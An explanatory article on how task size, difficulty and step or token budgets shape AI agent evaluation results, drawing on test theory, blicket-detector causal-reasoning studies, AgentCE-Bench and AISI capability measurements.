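# Choosing task size and step budgets for agent evaluations

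## How task size and budget decide what a test can show

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command, opening a document or carrying out an experiment, and using each result to choose what to do next. Developers use agent evaluations to decide whether a new version improves on the last, researchers use them to compare designs, and governments use them to judge what the most capable systems could do if misused. Early tests of language models mostly graded a single reply to a single question. An agent may take dozens or thousands of actions before it answers, so the evaluator must also decide how large a task to set and when to stop the agent, and both decisions affect the score.

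### The parts of an agent evaluation

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines testing "an agent" as testing both together. The guide shows why with results from CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published computational research. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. The same model scored 95% after Anthropic's staff fixed errors in the grading and task descriptions and moved it to a less restrictive harness. Anthropic does not separate the effects of the fixes from those of the new harness.

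An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from the first action to the final answer or the cut-off. For example, *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) adapts a task from child psychology in which researchers show children a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The agent must work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs all of them at once or only one. In each step, the agent places an object, removes one, or submits an answer. Suppose A and B are the blickets and the machine needs both. The agent places A, and nothing happens. It then removes A and places B, with the same result. When it adds A, the machine lights up. These four steps show that A and B light the machine together but not alone, but the agent still has to rule out the remaining objects.

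The evaluator of such a task chooses its size, the difficulty of its conditions and the budget. Size is the number of objects, slots or candidate answers. Alderete and colleagues built versions with three and five objects, which allow 8 and 32 different combinations on the machine. The conditions can make a task harder without making it larger. In the standard conditions, one reliable rule holds throughout, while in an extended condition the rule may change midway without warning, or the right objects may work only 70% of the time. The budget is the number of actions an agent can take, which was 50 with three objects and 75 with five.

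A step budget limits the number of actions an agent can take, and a token budget limits the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes. Evaluators also cap turns (exchanges between model and harness), elapsed time, money, or the number of experiments an agent may run. These units are not interchangeable, because reasoning between actions uses up a token budget but not a step budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) had to convert published limits into tokens to compare them, and for two benchmarks it could only estimate the equivalent from its own runs.

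A budget is binding when it is small enough to affect how agents work or how they score. For example, *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests how agents gather causal evidence and act on it. When Claude Opus 5.5 could run only 8 experiments, its success rate at finding working repairs fell by 13 points, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Task size and step budget also interact. If an evaluator adds objects without raising the budget, the agent has fewer steps per object, and a lower score could come from the extra objects or the tighter budget. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a formula to raise the budget with task size. Agents experiment on an imaginary crystal to learn how its properties affect one another. With *k* properties, an agent may make 4(*k* − 1) interventions, which is 8 for three properties and 24 for seven. This may not keep the budget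 equally tight, since the number of possible causal structures grows much faster than the budget.

### Ceilings, floors and the information in a pass or fail

Three hypothetical agents, one weak, one middling and one strong, each attempt an easy, a medium and a hard version of the same task. Their true chances of success might be as follows.

| Version of the task | Weak agent | Middling agent | Strong agent |
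|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Medium | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Hard | 1% | 2% | 5% |

If each agent runs twenty episodes of each version, the evaluator should expect about 19, 20 and 20 successes on the easy version, 5, 10 and 15 on the medium one, and 0, 0 and 1 on the hard one. Only the medium version shows that the agents differ. The easy version has a ceiling effect, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show differences, and the hard version has the corresponding floor effect near zero. Yet in every row, each agent's odds of success are about 2.7 times those of the agent to its left. The discriminating range is the set of settings that produce measurably different scores for agents of different ability.

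Test theory, the branch of statistics behind school examinations, puts a number on this. Its simplest model gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β on the same scale, and sets the chance of success at

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The table above follows this formula, with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 and difficulties of −4, 0 and 4. A single pass or fail reveals more about θ when p climbs steeply with ability and the outcome varies less by luck. The slope of p and the variance of a pass/fail result are both p(1 − p). Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, is here the slope squared divided by the variance, which is also p(1 − p). *test and item information functions in dexter* (2018), a guide to software for analysing examinations, gives the same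 expression and places its peak of 0.25 where ability equals difficulty.

| Chance of success, p | Information per episode, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | about 0.01 |

A task that an agent passes 70% of the time is nearly as informative about its ability as one it passes half the time. Tasks become much less informative as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. At 99%, an evaluator needs about 25 episodes to learn as much about ability as from one episode at 50%, so the expected success rate strongly affects how many episodes to plan for.

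All this assumes the formula's logistic (S-shaped) link between ability and success, and real tasks can depart from it. Some tasks separate agents more sharply than others, so the version of the formula in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) includes a discrimination parameter *a*. The information then becomes a²p(1 − p), so a task that separates agents sharply can give more information at an 80% success rate than a less sharp one gives at 50%. If an agent with no understanding would still guess right one time in four, the most informative success rate rises to about 68%, and the information there drops to about 0.15.

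The rule holds up reasonably well on actual agents. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used results from eight benchmarks to test which subset of tasks best preserved the agents' ranking on the full set. Tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had passed did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same number of tasks chosen at random gave 0.82, and the hardest tasks gave only 0.64. The easiest tasks did nearly as well as the best subset, at 0.89, but the benchmarks were so hard that, on four of the eight, the easiest tasks were largely the same ones that fell in the 30% to 70% range.

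The p in the formula is the success rate of the particular agents being compared, not a pass rate pooled over many agents. If half of the agents always solve a task and the other half never do, the pooled pass rate is 50%, and the task separates the two halves but can't rank the agents within either one. A test meant for agents of widely different ability therefore needs tasks of several difficulties.

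Tasks that agents almost always pass or always fail can still be useful. Anthropic recommends suites with pass rates near 100% for catching regressions, where a new version breaks something that used to work. It also warns that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

### Why an episode fails

Even in the discriminating range, failures with different causes can look the same in a table of results. One possible cause is that the agent is unable to do the task. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) gives an example from a task in which agents buy observations and experiments to find the causes of an outcome. A sound experiment varies one candidate cause and holds the rest fixed. With more budget and better tools, the agents tested more candidates but still did not hold the others fixed, so more steps alone would not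 correct the error.

A failure in a truncated run, where the budget ended the episode before the agent had finished, is little evidence about the agent's ability. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents questions that required them to find scientific papers and combine evidence from their figures and tables, and varied the limit on tool calls. When the limit rose from 5 to 10 calls, success increased and failures from hitting the limit fell sharply. Truncation is easy to miss in this design because an agent that runs out of steps gets one last chance to answer from what it has found, so a truncated run may be recorded as an ordinary wrong answer.

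In premature convergence, the agent itself stops gathering evidence too soon and settles on an answer or approach. Yang and colleagues found that failed runs in CausaLab left about half of their experiments unused, but successful runs left about as many, so unused budget alone is not enough to identify the problem. Failed runs were more likely to end with a theory that contradicted the agent's own measurements. When the researchers added a single step in which the agent checked its theory against its data, accuracy on the four-property tasks rose from 48% to 60%.

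To tell these causes apart, an evaluator needs a log of each episode and, ideally, a second run with a larger budget. A truncated run should improve with the larger budget. An agent that converges prematurely may gain little, because it was not using all the steps it had, but it may improve if something makes it check its work. If neither change helps, inability becomes the more plausible explanation. These causes can overlap. For example, an agent that wastes its steps on badly designed experiments and then hits the limit was cut off, but it might well have failed anyway.

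Premature convergence is also easy to confuse with a plateau, the part of a score curve (an agent's score plotted against its budget) where more budget adds almost nothing. A plateau is visible only when results are compared across budgets, whereas an agent converges within a single episode. Premature convergence can cause a plateau, because if agents habitually stop at half their budget, doubling it will hardly change their average score. But a plateau can also occur because agents are unable to do better, or because of the test itself. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve may flatten because the evaluator raised the token budget but forgot to raise a turn cap or timeout. In EpiBench, success barely changed between 10 and 15 calls, and few additional runs avoided hitting the limit. Dong and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor handling of evidence, which is plausible,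 although the curve covers only three budgets.

### Ranking agents and finding an agent's limit

How much budget is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to know. One purpose is to rank agents, for example to choose between two harnesses or to follow progress from year to year. Ranking is easier because the scores need not measure anything absolute, though it does require equal conditions and success rates that aren't close to 0% or 100%. When Ndzomga used small sets of tasks to predict the results of agents held out at random, the predicted order correlated at 0.90 with the true one, even though the best selection method explained only 54% of the variation in scores.

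The other purpose is to find the most an agent can do. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know this, because a well-funded attacker will not stop at the evaluator's budget. For this purpose, every truncated run is a measurement error. McFadyen and colleagues therefore allowed between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens, and up to 999 submissions per episode.

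The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has had to use cybersecurity tasks for both purposes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* mainly measures a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable over time, and acknowledged that the cap understates what they can do. Without the cap, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate the horizon. Even with it, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

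AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for its simulated attacks on whole computer networks. A tight cap would have left scores on these tests near zero. One of the simulations would take a human expert about 20 hours, and according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest ones first. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tried, the result is only a lower bound on the agent's ability.

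A small budget can therefore keep a ranking useful when models would otherwise all score near the maximum, but it also changes what the ranking measures. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. One recent model's horizon grew from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. Under the lower cap, such a model looks closer to its predecessors than it would with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, which would both separate the models and show what they can do with more tokens. This would be expensive, since Ndzomga estimates that running a typical agent once through a set of established benchmarks, at a single budget, already costs about $800 in model fees.

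## Choosing the number of objects and candidate answers

The blicket detector is useful for studying task size because an evaluator can count the possibilities in each version. Under the conjunctive rule, the machine activates only when all the blickets are present at once, and under the disjunctive rule any one is enough. The remaining objects, called distractors, have no effect. In the version by Alderete and colleagues, an agent succeeds only if it names the exact set of blickets and the right rule.

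### From three objects to five

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the detector in 2000 to study how young children learn about causes. Later experiments found that preschoolers readily infer a conjunctive rule when the evidence supports it, while adults tend to assume a disjunctive one. In 2022 Kosoy and colleagues built a virtual detector and let children experiment freely with three objects. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) then adapted it for machine-learning systems. Three objects were enough to challenge the systems of the time. According to Alderete and colleagues, trained agents failed on arrangements they had not seen in training, and the language models GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the causes from a record of observations.

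By 2026, three objects were too few to challenge agents on the standard rules. Alderete and colleagues compared three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first had only a description of the task. The second also had a "context graph", a map of stages that led it from testing single objects to testing combinations, weighing the evidence and verifying its answer. The third had the same map plus monitors that could add new stages when the evidence stopped making sense. In pilot runs with three objects, all the agents solved the standard rules easily. The researchers excluded these pilots from their formal analysis, partly because of this ceiling effect and partly because of a software bug in one of the harder conditions. They then used five objects, two blickets and three distractors, expecting this to separate the agents on the harder conditions while keeping the task solvable.

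### What two more objects add

With *n* objects, 2^n different sets can go on the machine, counting the empty one. The number of possible answers grows at a similar rate. Any non-empty set could be the blickets, and either rule could apply, so there are 2(2^n − 1) answers, or 14 with three objects and 62 with five. Some of these answers describe the same machine. If A is the only blicket, "all blickets" and "any blicket" both mean A, and no experiment can tell the rules apart. Counting each single-object rule once leaves

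2(2^n − 1) − n

distinguishable hypotheses, which is 11 for three objects and 57 for five. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, use the rounder figure of 2^(n+1), which also includes the empty set and counts single-object rules twice. The overlap has a practical consequence: an evaluator who grades the rule as well as the objects should always use at least two blickets, or the correct answer will be ambiguous.

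Going from three objects to five therefore multiplies the hypotheses by about five but adds much less work. Each test has two outcomes, so *t* tests can distinguish at most 2^t hypotheses. Guaranteeing an answer thus takes at least four tests with three objects and at least six with five. A simple routine comes fairly close to these minimums. The agent first tests each object alone. If two or more of them light the machine, the rule is disjunctive and those objects are the blickets. If none does, the rule is conjunctive, so the agent puts everything on the machine and then tests it with each object removed in turn. The light goes out only when the missing object is a blicket. The routine takes at most 2n tests, not counting the full set, which always lights the machine. If the agent can move only one object per step, the routine takes at most 5n − 3 moves.

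| Objects | Possible sets | Distinguishable hypotheses | Minimum tests | Tests in the simple routine | Moves in the simple routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 26 | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| 5 | 32 | 57 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| 8 | 256 | 502 | 9 | 16 | 37 |

The number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of objects, but the length of the routine grows only linearly. An agent that can carry out the routine with three objects only has to continue it a little longer with five. Consistent with this, all three of Alderete and colleagues' agents still scored 100% on both standard rules with five objects. Their scores differed only in an extended condition, where the rule changed midway.

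Increasing the number of objects from three to five lowers the chance that a random answer is right from 7% to less than 2%. It also allows more distinct tasks. With two blickets and two rules, there are 6 different machines with three objects and 20 with five. But larger tasks tend to cost more. Episodes ranged from $0.17, with three objects and 20 steps, to $3.16, with five objects, 100 steps and the full harness, although much of that difference comes from the longer step budget and the harness.

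### When a small task is enough

The agents that reached the ceiling with three objects all used the same strong model, so small tasks may still distinguish between different models. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave six models a version of the task with four objects, two of them causal. They called the causal objects "nexioms" to reduce the effect of familiarity with blicket studies. Each model played 24 episodes per rule, four for each of the six possible pairs of causal objects. The table shows the number of episodes in which each model identified both the causal objects and the rule.

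| Model | Conjunctive (of 24) | Disjunctive (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 22 | 24 |
| gpt-5-mini | 15 | 23 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 10 | 19 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 8 | 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 18 |
| deepseek-chat | 1 | 11 |

Under the conjunctive rule, four objects were enough to spread the models over almost the whole scale. Under the disjunctive rule, also with four objects, three of the six models were at or near the ceiling, and deepseek-reasoner, which solved only 8 conjunctive episodes, tied with gpt-5. The rule therefore determined whether the task could separate these models. Among adults who experimented freely, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, with 34 of 51 solving the conjunctive version and 48 of 51 the disjunctive one.

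The models succeeded without especially clever searches. In the conjunctive episodes they solved, the models' averages ranged from 7.5 to 13.8 tests, while the simple routine needs at most 8. A team comparing several models could reasonably start with four objects and enlarge the task only if most of the models score near the maximum.

### Four objects against eight

GX-Chen and colleagues gave agents four or eight objects, two of which were always blickets, and up to 32 steps to move objects on or off the machine one at a time. The agents then had to say whether each object was a blicket, and an episode counted as correct only if every answer was right. All the language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worst with eight objects and a conjunctive rule. A program that always chose the most informative next move found every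 blicket at both sizes, so the larger task was solvable within the step limit.

The cause of the drop is harder to determine. The limit was 32 steps at both sizes, but the simple routine needs up to 17 moves with four objects and 37 with eight. An agent using a correct but slow method would finish the small task but could run out of steps on the large one. Under the disjunctive rule, the routine can stop after testing single objects, which takes 15 moves even with eight objects, so the step limit may also have contributed to the poor conjunctive scores. Requiring every object to be judged correctly would also lower scores on the larger task, even if eight objects posed no new kind of problem. An agent that judges each object correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right in 81% of episodes but all eight in only 66%.

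GX-Chen and colleagues tested how well models interpret evidence separately from how well they gather it. They gave the models a record of the experiments their optimal program had run with eight objects. Under the conjunctive rule, all the models did better with this record than with one of GPT-4o's exploration, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. The others were losing points both by running uninformative experiments and by misreading good ones. An evaluator can run the same check whenever a larger task lowers scores, provided a program can solve the task.

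In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) also used four and eight objects, but they varied the number of blickets (two or three) and the rule at the same time. Besides the standard rules, they included one under which exactly one blicket must be on the machine. They ran 16 episodes per model for each of the 12 combinations, 192 in total. Success ranged from 11% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 80% for QwQ-32B, a good spread for comparing models. However, they pooled the scores across sizes, so these results do not show how much the extra objects affected success. Splitting the episodes by size would leave 96 in each half, enough to estimate a 50% success rate with a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 12 points for a single combination of 16 episodes.

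The instructions can change the number of candidate answers more than the number of objects does. Alderete and colleagues told their agents that the rule was either conjunctive or disjunctive, but Jhaveri and colleagues said only that there was a hidden rule. With four objects, an agent that knows the two standard rules has 26 hypotheses to consider. An agent told only that a rule exists, if it takes this literally, has to consider every way of assigning on or off to the 16 possible combinations of objects, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 hypotheses. In one of Jhaveri and colleagues' sample dialogues, the model starts by guessing that at least two of three particular objects must be present, a rule that Alderete and colleagues' agents had no reason to consider. Two blicket studies with the same number of objects can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, so an evaluator should report what the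 agents knew about the possible rules along with the object count.

### Separating length from difficulty

In most benchmarks, longer tasks are also harder in other ways. In τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, telecom tasks take about 60 steps on average and retail tasks about 27. Three models scored 34–49% on telecom and 74–79% on retail, but we can't tell from these figures alone whether length or content made telecom harder. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) cites this example and offers a planning task in which the evaluator sets length and difficulty separately.

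The agent receives a partly completed grid, such as a timetable of five days with seven slots each, and must fill the hidden slots. Each hidden slot has 25 candidates and its own conditions, for instance that the course must cost no more than 460. The timetable must also meet overall conditions, such as a maximum total price. Most of the wrong candidates break a slot's own conditions, so the agent can reject them without looking at the rest of the grid. The others, called decoys, fit the slot but make the complete timetable invalid. The generator checks that each decoy would break an overall condition even if the agent filled every later slot correctly. Where possible, it selects decoys whose violation cannot be detected until later slots are filled, so that the agent has to plan ahead.

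The number of hidden slots sets the task's length, and the number of decoys is meant to set its difficulty. One example has five hidden slots and 15 decoys, with four of the slots getting 7, 5, 2 and 1. Each slot starts with 25 candidates, so there are 25^5, or nearly 10 million, ways to fill them all. After the agent applies each slot's own conditions, 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 288 combinations remain, and only one satisfies the overall conditions. Without decoys, filtering each slot would leave exactly one answer, so adding slots would only make the agent repeat the same small job.

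Yang and colleagues tested each setting with three Qwen3.5 models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With no decoys, they raised the number of hidden slots from 1 to 21, and the number of steps the models took rose roughly in proportion. With 15 hidden slots, they raised the number of decoys from 0 to 25, and all three models' scores fell. Both settings work, but they are not fully independent, because the total number of decoys is divided among the slots. Ten decoys leave 11 combinations to consider if they are all in one slot, but 2^10 = 1,024 if they are spread over ten slots, one per slot. Evaluators measuring the effect of decoys should therefore compare scores at a fixed number of slots, as Yang and colleagues did.

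### Where the models separate

The main experiment combined six slot counts with nine decoy counts, giving 54 settings. Each model attempted one task per setting in each of six domains, such as travel and meal planning, for a total of 324 tasks. The table shows the results for the Qwen3.5 family. The three largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their sizes are not directly comparable with those of the others.

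| Qwen3.5 model | Tasks solved (of 324) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 2 | 0.6% |
| 2B | 11 | 3.4% |
| 4B | 117 | 36.1% |
| 9B | 149 | 46.0% |
| 27B | 242 | 74.7% |
| 35B (mixture) | 224 | 69.1% |
| 122B (mixture) | 243 | 75.0% |
| 397B (mixture) | 275 | 84.9% |

The clearest separations are between the 2B and 4B models (33 percentage points) and between the 9B and 27B models (29 points). The 4B and 9B models are 10 points apart, which is more than chance would usually produce with 324 tasks per model. The 6-point gap between the 35B and 122B models could be due to chance.

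The totals also give a minimum number of settings at the floor or ceiling. Since the 0.8B model solved only two tasks, it must have scored zero at 52 or more of the 54 settings. The 2B model scored zero at 43 or more, so most of the benchmark could not separate these two. The 397B model failed 49 tasks, so it must have solved all six tasks at five settings or more. The 0.8B model averaged 284 steps per task and the 9B model only 134, so the small models' failures did not come from giving up quickly. Some may reflect rambling more than poor planning, because a run counted as a failure if the model exceeded the per-reply output limit more than three times.

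Yang and colleagues plot each model's scores as a heatmap by number of slots and number of decoys. The weakest models score near zero almost everywhere, while the stronger ones do worse as either number rises. Settings with many slots and decoys should therefore separate strong models, and settings with few of each should separate weak ones. Yang and colleagues present the heatmaps as a way to find the limit of what each model can do, but each cell contains only six tasks. A model with a true success rate of 61% would still solve all six about 5% of the time, so a perfect score in one cell is weak evidence that the model can solve nearly every task at that setting. Averages over a whole row or column are more reliable because they cover 54 tasks for each slot count and 36 for each decoy count.

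### When to add objects and when to add decoys

Adding objects or slots is most useful when agents can already do each part of the task but differ in how reliably they do it. If an agent gets each part right with probability *q*, its errors are independent, and one error fails the episode, it completes a task of *n* parts with probability q^n. Two agents with reliabilities of 99% and 95% differ by 4 points on a single part, but on 21 parts they would score 81% and 34%. The same formula gives a starting size for a pilot. An agent that is right 95% of the time per part succeeds in about half of its episodes at 14 parts, and one that is right 99% of the time does so at about 69. For agents that make no mistakes at five objects, like Alderete and colleagues', it might take a very large and expensive task to reveal a difference in scores.

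Longer tasks also magnify errors that the agent didn't cause. When Yang and colleagues made AgentCE-Bench's tools fail at random on 10% or 30% of calls, scores fell at every setting, and tasks with many slots and decoys were particularly sensitive to the failures. An evaluator should fix unreliable tools before lengthening a task, or the scores will partly measure the tools' reliability.

Decoys are the better choice when agents handle each part reliably and the evaluator wants to know whether they can consider several choices at once. They can make a task harder without adding slots, but they are harder to build because each one must look right on its own, be wrong in every complete solution, and leave the task with exactly one correct answer. The distractors in the blicket task are not decoys in this sense because one well-chosen test is enough to rule out each one, which helps explain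 why adding them challenged the agents so little.

Adding blickets changes the task more than adding distractors does. Under a conjunctive rule with two blickets, a randomly chosen set of objects has a one in four chance of lighting the machine, whether there are three objects or eight. With three blickets, the chance falls to one in eight, and an agent that tests only single objects and pairs will never light the machine. An evaluator who enlarges the task can therefore also raise the number of blickets, and vary it between episodes so that agents cannot learn to expect two.

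The q^n formula can also help check whether a larger task only repeats the smaller one. If an agent solves 90% of one-slot tasks, repetition alone would predict that it solves about 59% of five-slot tasks. A score close to that suggests that the extra slots mainly test reliability. If the score is much lower, the larger task may require something new, such as keeping track of how choices interact, but the evaluator should first check that the agents did not run out of steps. Before paying to run agents, the evaluator can write a short program that follows a fixed routine, like the one for blickets, and run it at both sizes. If the program solves the larger version just by running longer, a capable agent probably will too.

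## Making the rules harder when a larger task is not enough

If extra objects only make an agent repeat a method it already has, the evaluator can instead change what the agent has to work out, which can make a task of any size hard. In a second task from Jhaveri and colleagues, modelled on a 1960 psychology experiment, the agent proposes three numbers, learns whether they fit a hidden rule, and guesses the rule. The task never grows beyond three numbers, but eleven models' success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Hidden rules are also hard for stronger models. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses grid puzzles whose rules the player must discover by experiment, and the best of 18 leading models solved only 24% of the levels in its private test.

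Alderete and colleagues made the rules harder because all their agents scored at the ceiling under the standard ones. Each extended condition breaks an assumption that the agents have no reason to doubt: that the rule stays the same, that only the choice of objects matters, or that the same objects always give the same result.

### The three agents and the three extended conditions

All three agents received the same instructions, which included no hint that anything beyond the two standard rules could happen. The bare agent received only these instructions. The graph agent also had the context graph, and at every step its prompt showed the current stage's aim, some guidelines and the stages it could move to next.

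The monitored agent had the same graph, plus four monitors. One checks for changed rules and can act once ten steps have passed. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the last five messages and a summary of the agent's exploration, then rates from 0 to 10 how clearly a rule that used to work has stopped working. If the score is 6 or more, the harness adds a new stage to the graph and inserts a notice that the rule appears to have changed. Two other monitors check for signs that order or chance matters, and the last checks for a machine that has never lit up.

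The researchers wrote these monitors by hand with the extended conditions in mind, so the comparison shows how much a well-aimed hint helps. It provides much less evidence about whether an agent could think of the possibility itself.

Each extended condition starts with a conjunctive rule, for example that A and B must both be on the machine. In the changed-rule condition, which Alderete and colleagues call the "hidden moderator", the rule changes without notice after the machine has lit up N times. In the order condition, the machine lights up only when A goes on before B. In the chance condition, the right objects light the machine only 70% of the time.

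The answer format is the same as under the standard rules, and there are no questions about order or chance. An agent can therefore pass the order condition by happening to place the objects in the right order, without noticing that order matters.

### A rule that changes midway

Suppose N is 3 and the first rule needs A and B. The agent lights the machine with A and B, then lights it twice more while checking that the other objects make no difference. After the third activation, the rule changes so that C alone lights the machine. The next time the agent tries A and B, nothing happens. It has to give up an answer it has confirmed three times and start again.

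Psychologists have long used unannounced rule changes in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. People match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes after a run of correct answers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gave ten models from 2025 this test and two other cognitive tests. The models did best on card sorting, and when the cards were described in text, the top models matched or exceeded human participants. Switching between a few familiar rules may therefore be too easy to separate strong models. The blicket version is harder because the agent has to work out both the objects and the rule again.

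The two tests also end differently. In the card test, participants sort until they have completed a set number of rules or run out of guesses. In the blicket task, the agent decides when to answer and may do so just after the rule has changed.

### The exactly-N trap

Alderete and colleagues noticed this problem in their fourth run and sorted the episodes into three groups. If the machine lights up fewer than N times, the rule never changes, and every agent's answer in these episodes was correct. If it lights up exactly N times, the agent has triggered the change but answers before seeing any sign of it, so the grader marks the answer wrong even though it fits all the evidence the agent has. If it lights up more than N times, the agent has continued under the new rule and had a chance to learn it. They call these last episodes "reasoning-eligible", and reasoning-eligible accuracy is the share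 of them that the agent gets right.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) requires that an agent succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The changed-rule condition doesn't meet this requirement, because an agent that stops early passes without having to revise anything, and an agent that stops at exactly N activations fails even though it had nothing to revise.

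The table shows how the episodes divided. The easy second rule needs only C. Its results combine three runs with N = 3, for a total of 110 episodes per agent. The hard second rule needs C, D and E together, and its results come from 50 episodes per agent. All these episodes had a limit of 75 steps.

| Second rule | Agent | Rule never changed (all right) | Exactly N (all wrong) | Reasoning-eligible: right / total | Reasoning-eligible accuracy | Raw accuracy |
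|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Bare | 17 | 12 | 79 / 81 | 97.5% | 87.3% |
| Easy | Graph | 11 | 24 | 74 / 75 | 98.7% | 77.3% |
| Easy | Monitored | 4 | 10 | 94 / 96 | 97.9% | 89.1% |
| Hard | Bare | 13 | 7 | 22 / 30 | 73.3% | 70% |
| Hard | Graph | 3 | 14 | 31 / 33 | 93.9% | 68% |
| Hard | Monitored | 4 | 3 | 41 / 43 | 95.3% | 90% |

With the easy rule, all three agents nearly always found the new answer once they continued past the change. Their raw scores differed mainly because they fell into the trap at different rates. The monitored agent beat the bare one by only two episodes out of 110, so this condition mostly separated the graph agent from the other two.

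### Making the second rule harder

The hard rule brought the bare agent's reasoning-eligible accuracy below this second ceiling without adding any objects. When C alone is enough, half of the 32 possible sets light the machine, and testing single objects finds the answer. When the machine needs C, D and E together, only 4 of the 32 sets light it. An earlier run of 120 episodes had also tried second rules that needed a pair of objects, but it was the triple that brought accuracy below the ceiling.

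In all eight reasoning-eligible episodes that the bare agent failed, it answered that all five objects were blickets. Putting all five on the machine does light it, but removing them one at a time would have shown within five tests that A and B were unnecessary. The agent had noticed the change but failed to narrow down the cause. The graph agent, which was prompted to compare different groups of objects, made this mistake much less often (p = 0.038 for the difference in accuracy). Adding the monitors barely changed reasoning-eligible accuracy any further.

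The graph agent looks slightly worse than the bare agent in raw accuracy. It explored enough to trigger the rule change in 47 of its 50 episodes, compared with 37 for the bare agent, but in 14 of those 47 it answered at exactly N activations. The bare agent got 13 of its 35 correct answers by stopping before the rule changed. The monitored agent explored almost as much as the graph agent but answered at exactly N activations only three times (p = 0.003 for the difference from the graph agent's 14), which is why its raw accuracy was 90%.

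Raw accuracy reflects both how long an agent explores and how well it reasons, and neither the raw nor the filtered score would be enough alone. *EvoBelief* (2026), which also tests agents under a silent rule change, reports scores before and after the change separately. Doing the same in the blicket task would at least stop the bare agent's early answers from counting as successful revisions.

### Comparing only the episodes that continued

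Reasoning-eligible accuracy removes the trap but introduces a selection problem, because the agents' behaviour determines which episodes count. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2019), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn political scientists that if they drop participants because of something that happened after the treatment began, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable, which can bias the results in any direction and by any amount. In the blicket task, the treatment is the harness, which affects how long an agent explores. The bare agent's 30 eligible episodes may therefore have been easier or harder to solve than the graph agent's 33.

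In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) used simulated household tasks to compare a model trained to imitate examples with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. They let one version make the opening moves and the other finish, and asked whether switching to the better finisher helped more when the better version had also made the opening moves. It did when they counted every episode, but when they kept only episodes that had reached a point two actions from success, the estimated benefit was smaller when the better version had made the opening moves, though the margin of error was wide.

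Under the hard second rule, the bare agent did not continue past the change in 20 of its 50 episodes. If it had continued, it might have solved none or all of them, so its accuracy over all 50 would lie between 44% and 84%. The range is 62% to 96% for the graph agent and 82% to 96% for the monitored one. Before allowing for sampling error, the monitored agent's lead over the bare agent is almost certain to hold. The graph agent's lead is less secure because its range overlaps widely with the bare agent's.

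A simpler measure, which needs no filtering, is the share of all episodes in which the agent found the second rule. The bare agent found it in 22 of its 50 episodes (44%), the graph agent in 31 (62%) and the monitored agent in 41 (82%). Each percentage is the share of episodes that were eligible multiplied by the accuracy within them. For the graph agent, this is 66% × 93.9% = 62%. By this measure, the gap between the bare and graph agents could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). The measure counts an early answer as a failure even though it was correct when the agent gave it, so an evaluator should also report the eligible share and the accuracy separately.

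Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that they devised the metric only after seeing the trap. They had identified the trap before they ran the hard second rule, so they are unlikely to have chosen the metric to suit those results. A greater concern is that they also made it their main measure for the earlier runs, including the one where they found the trap.

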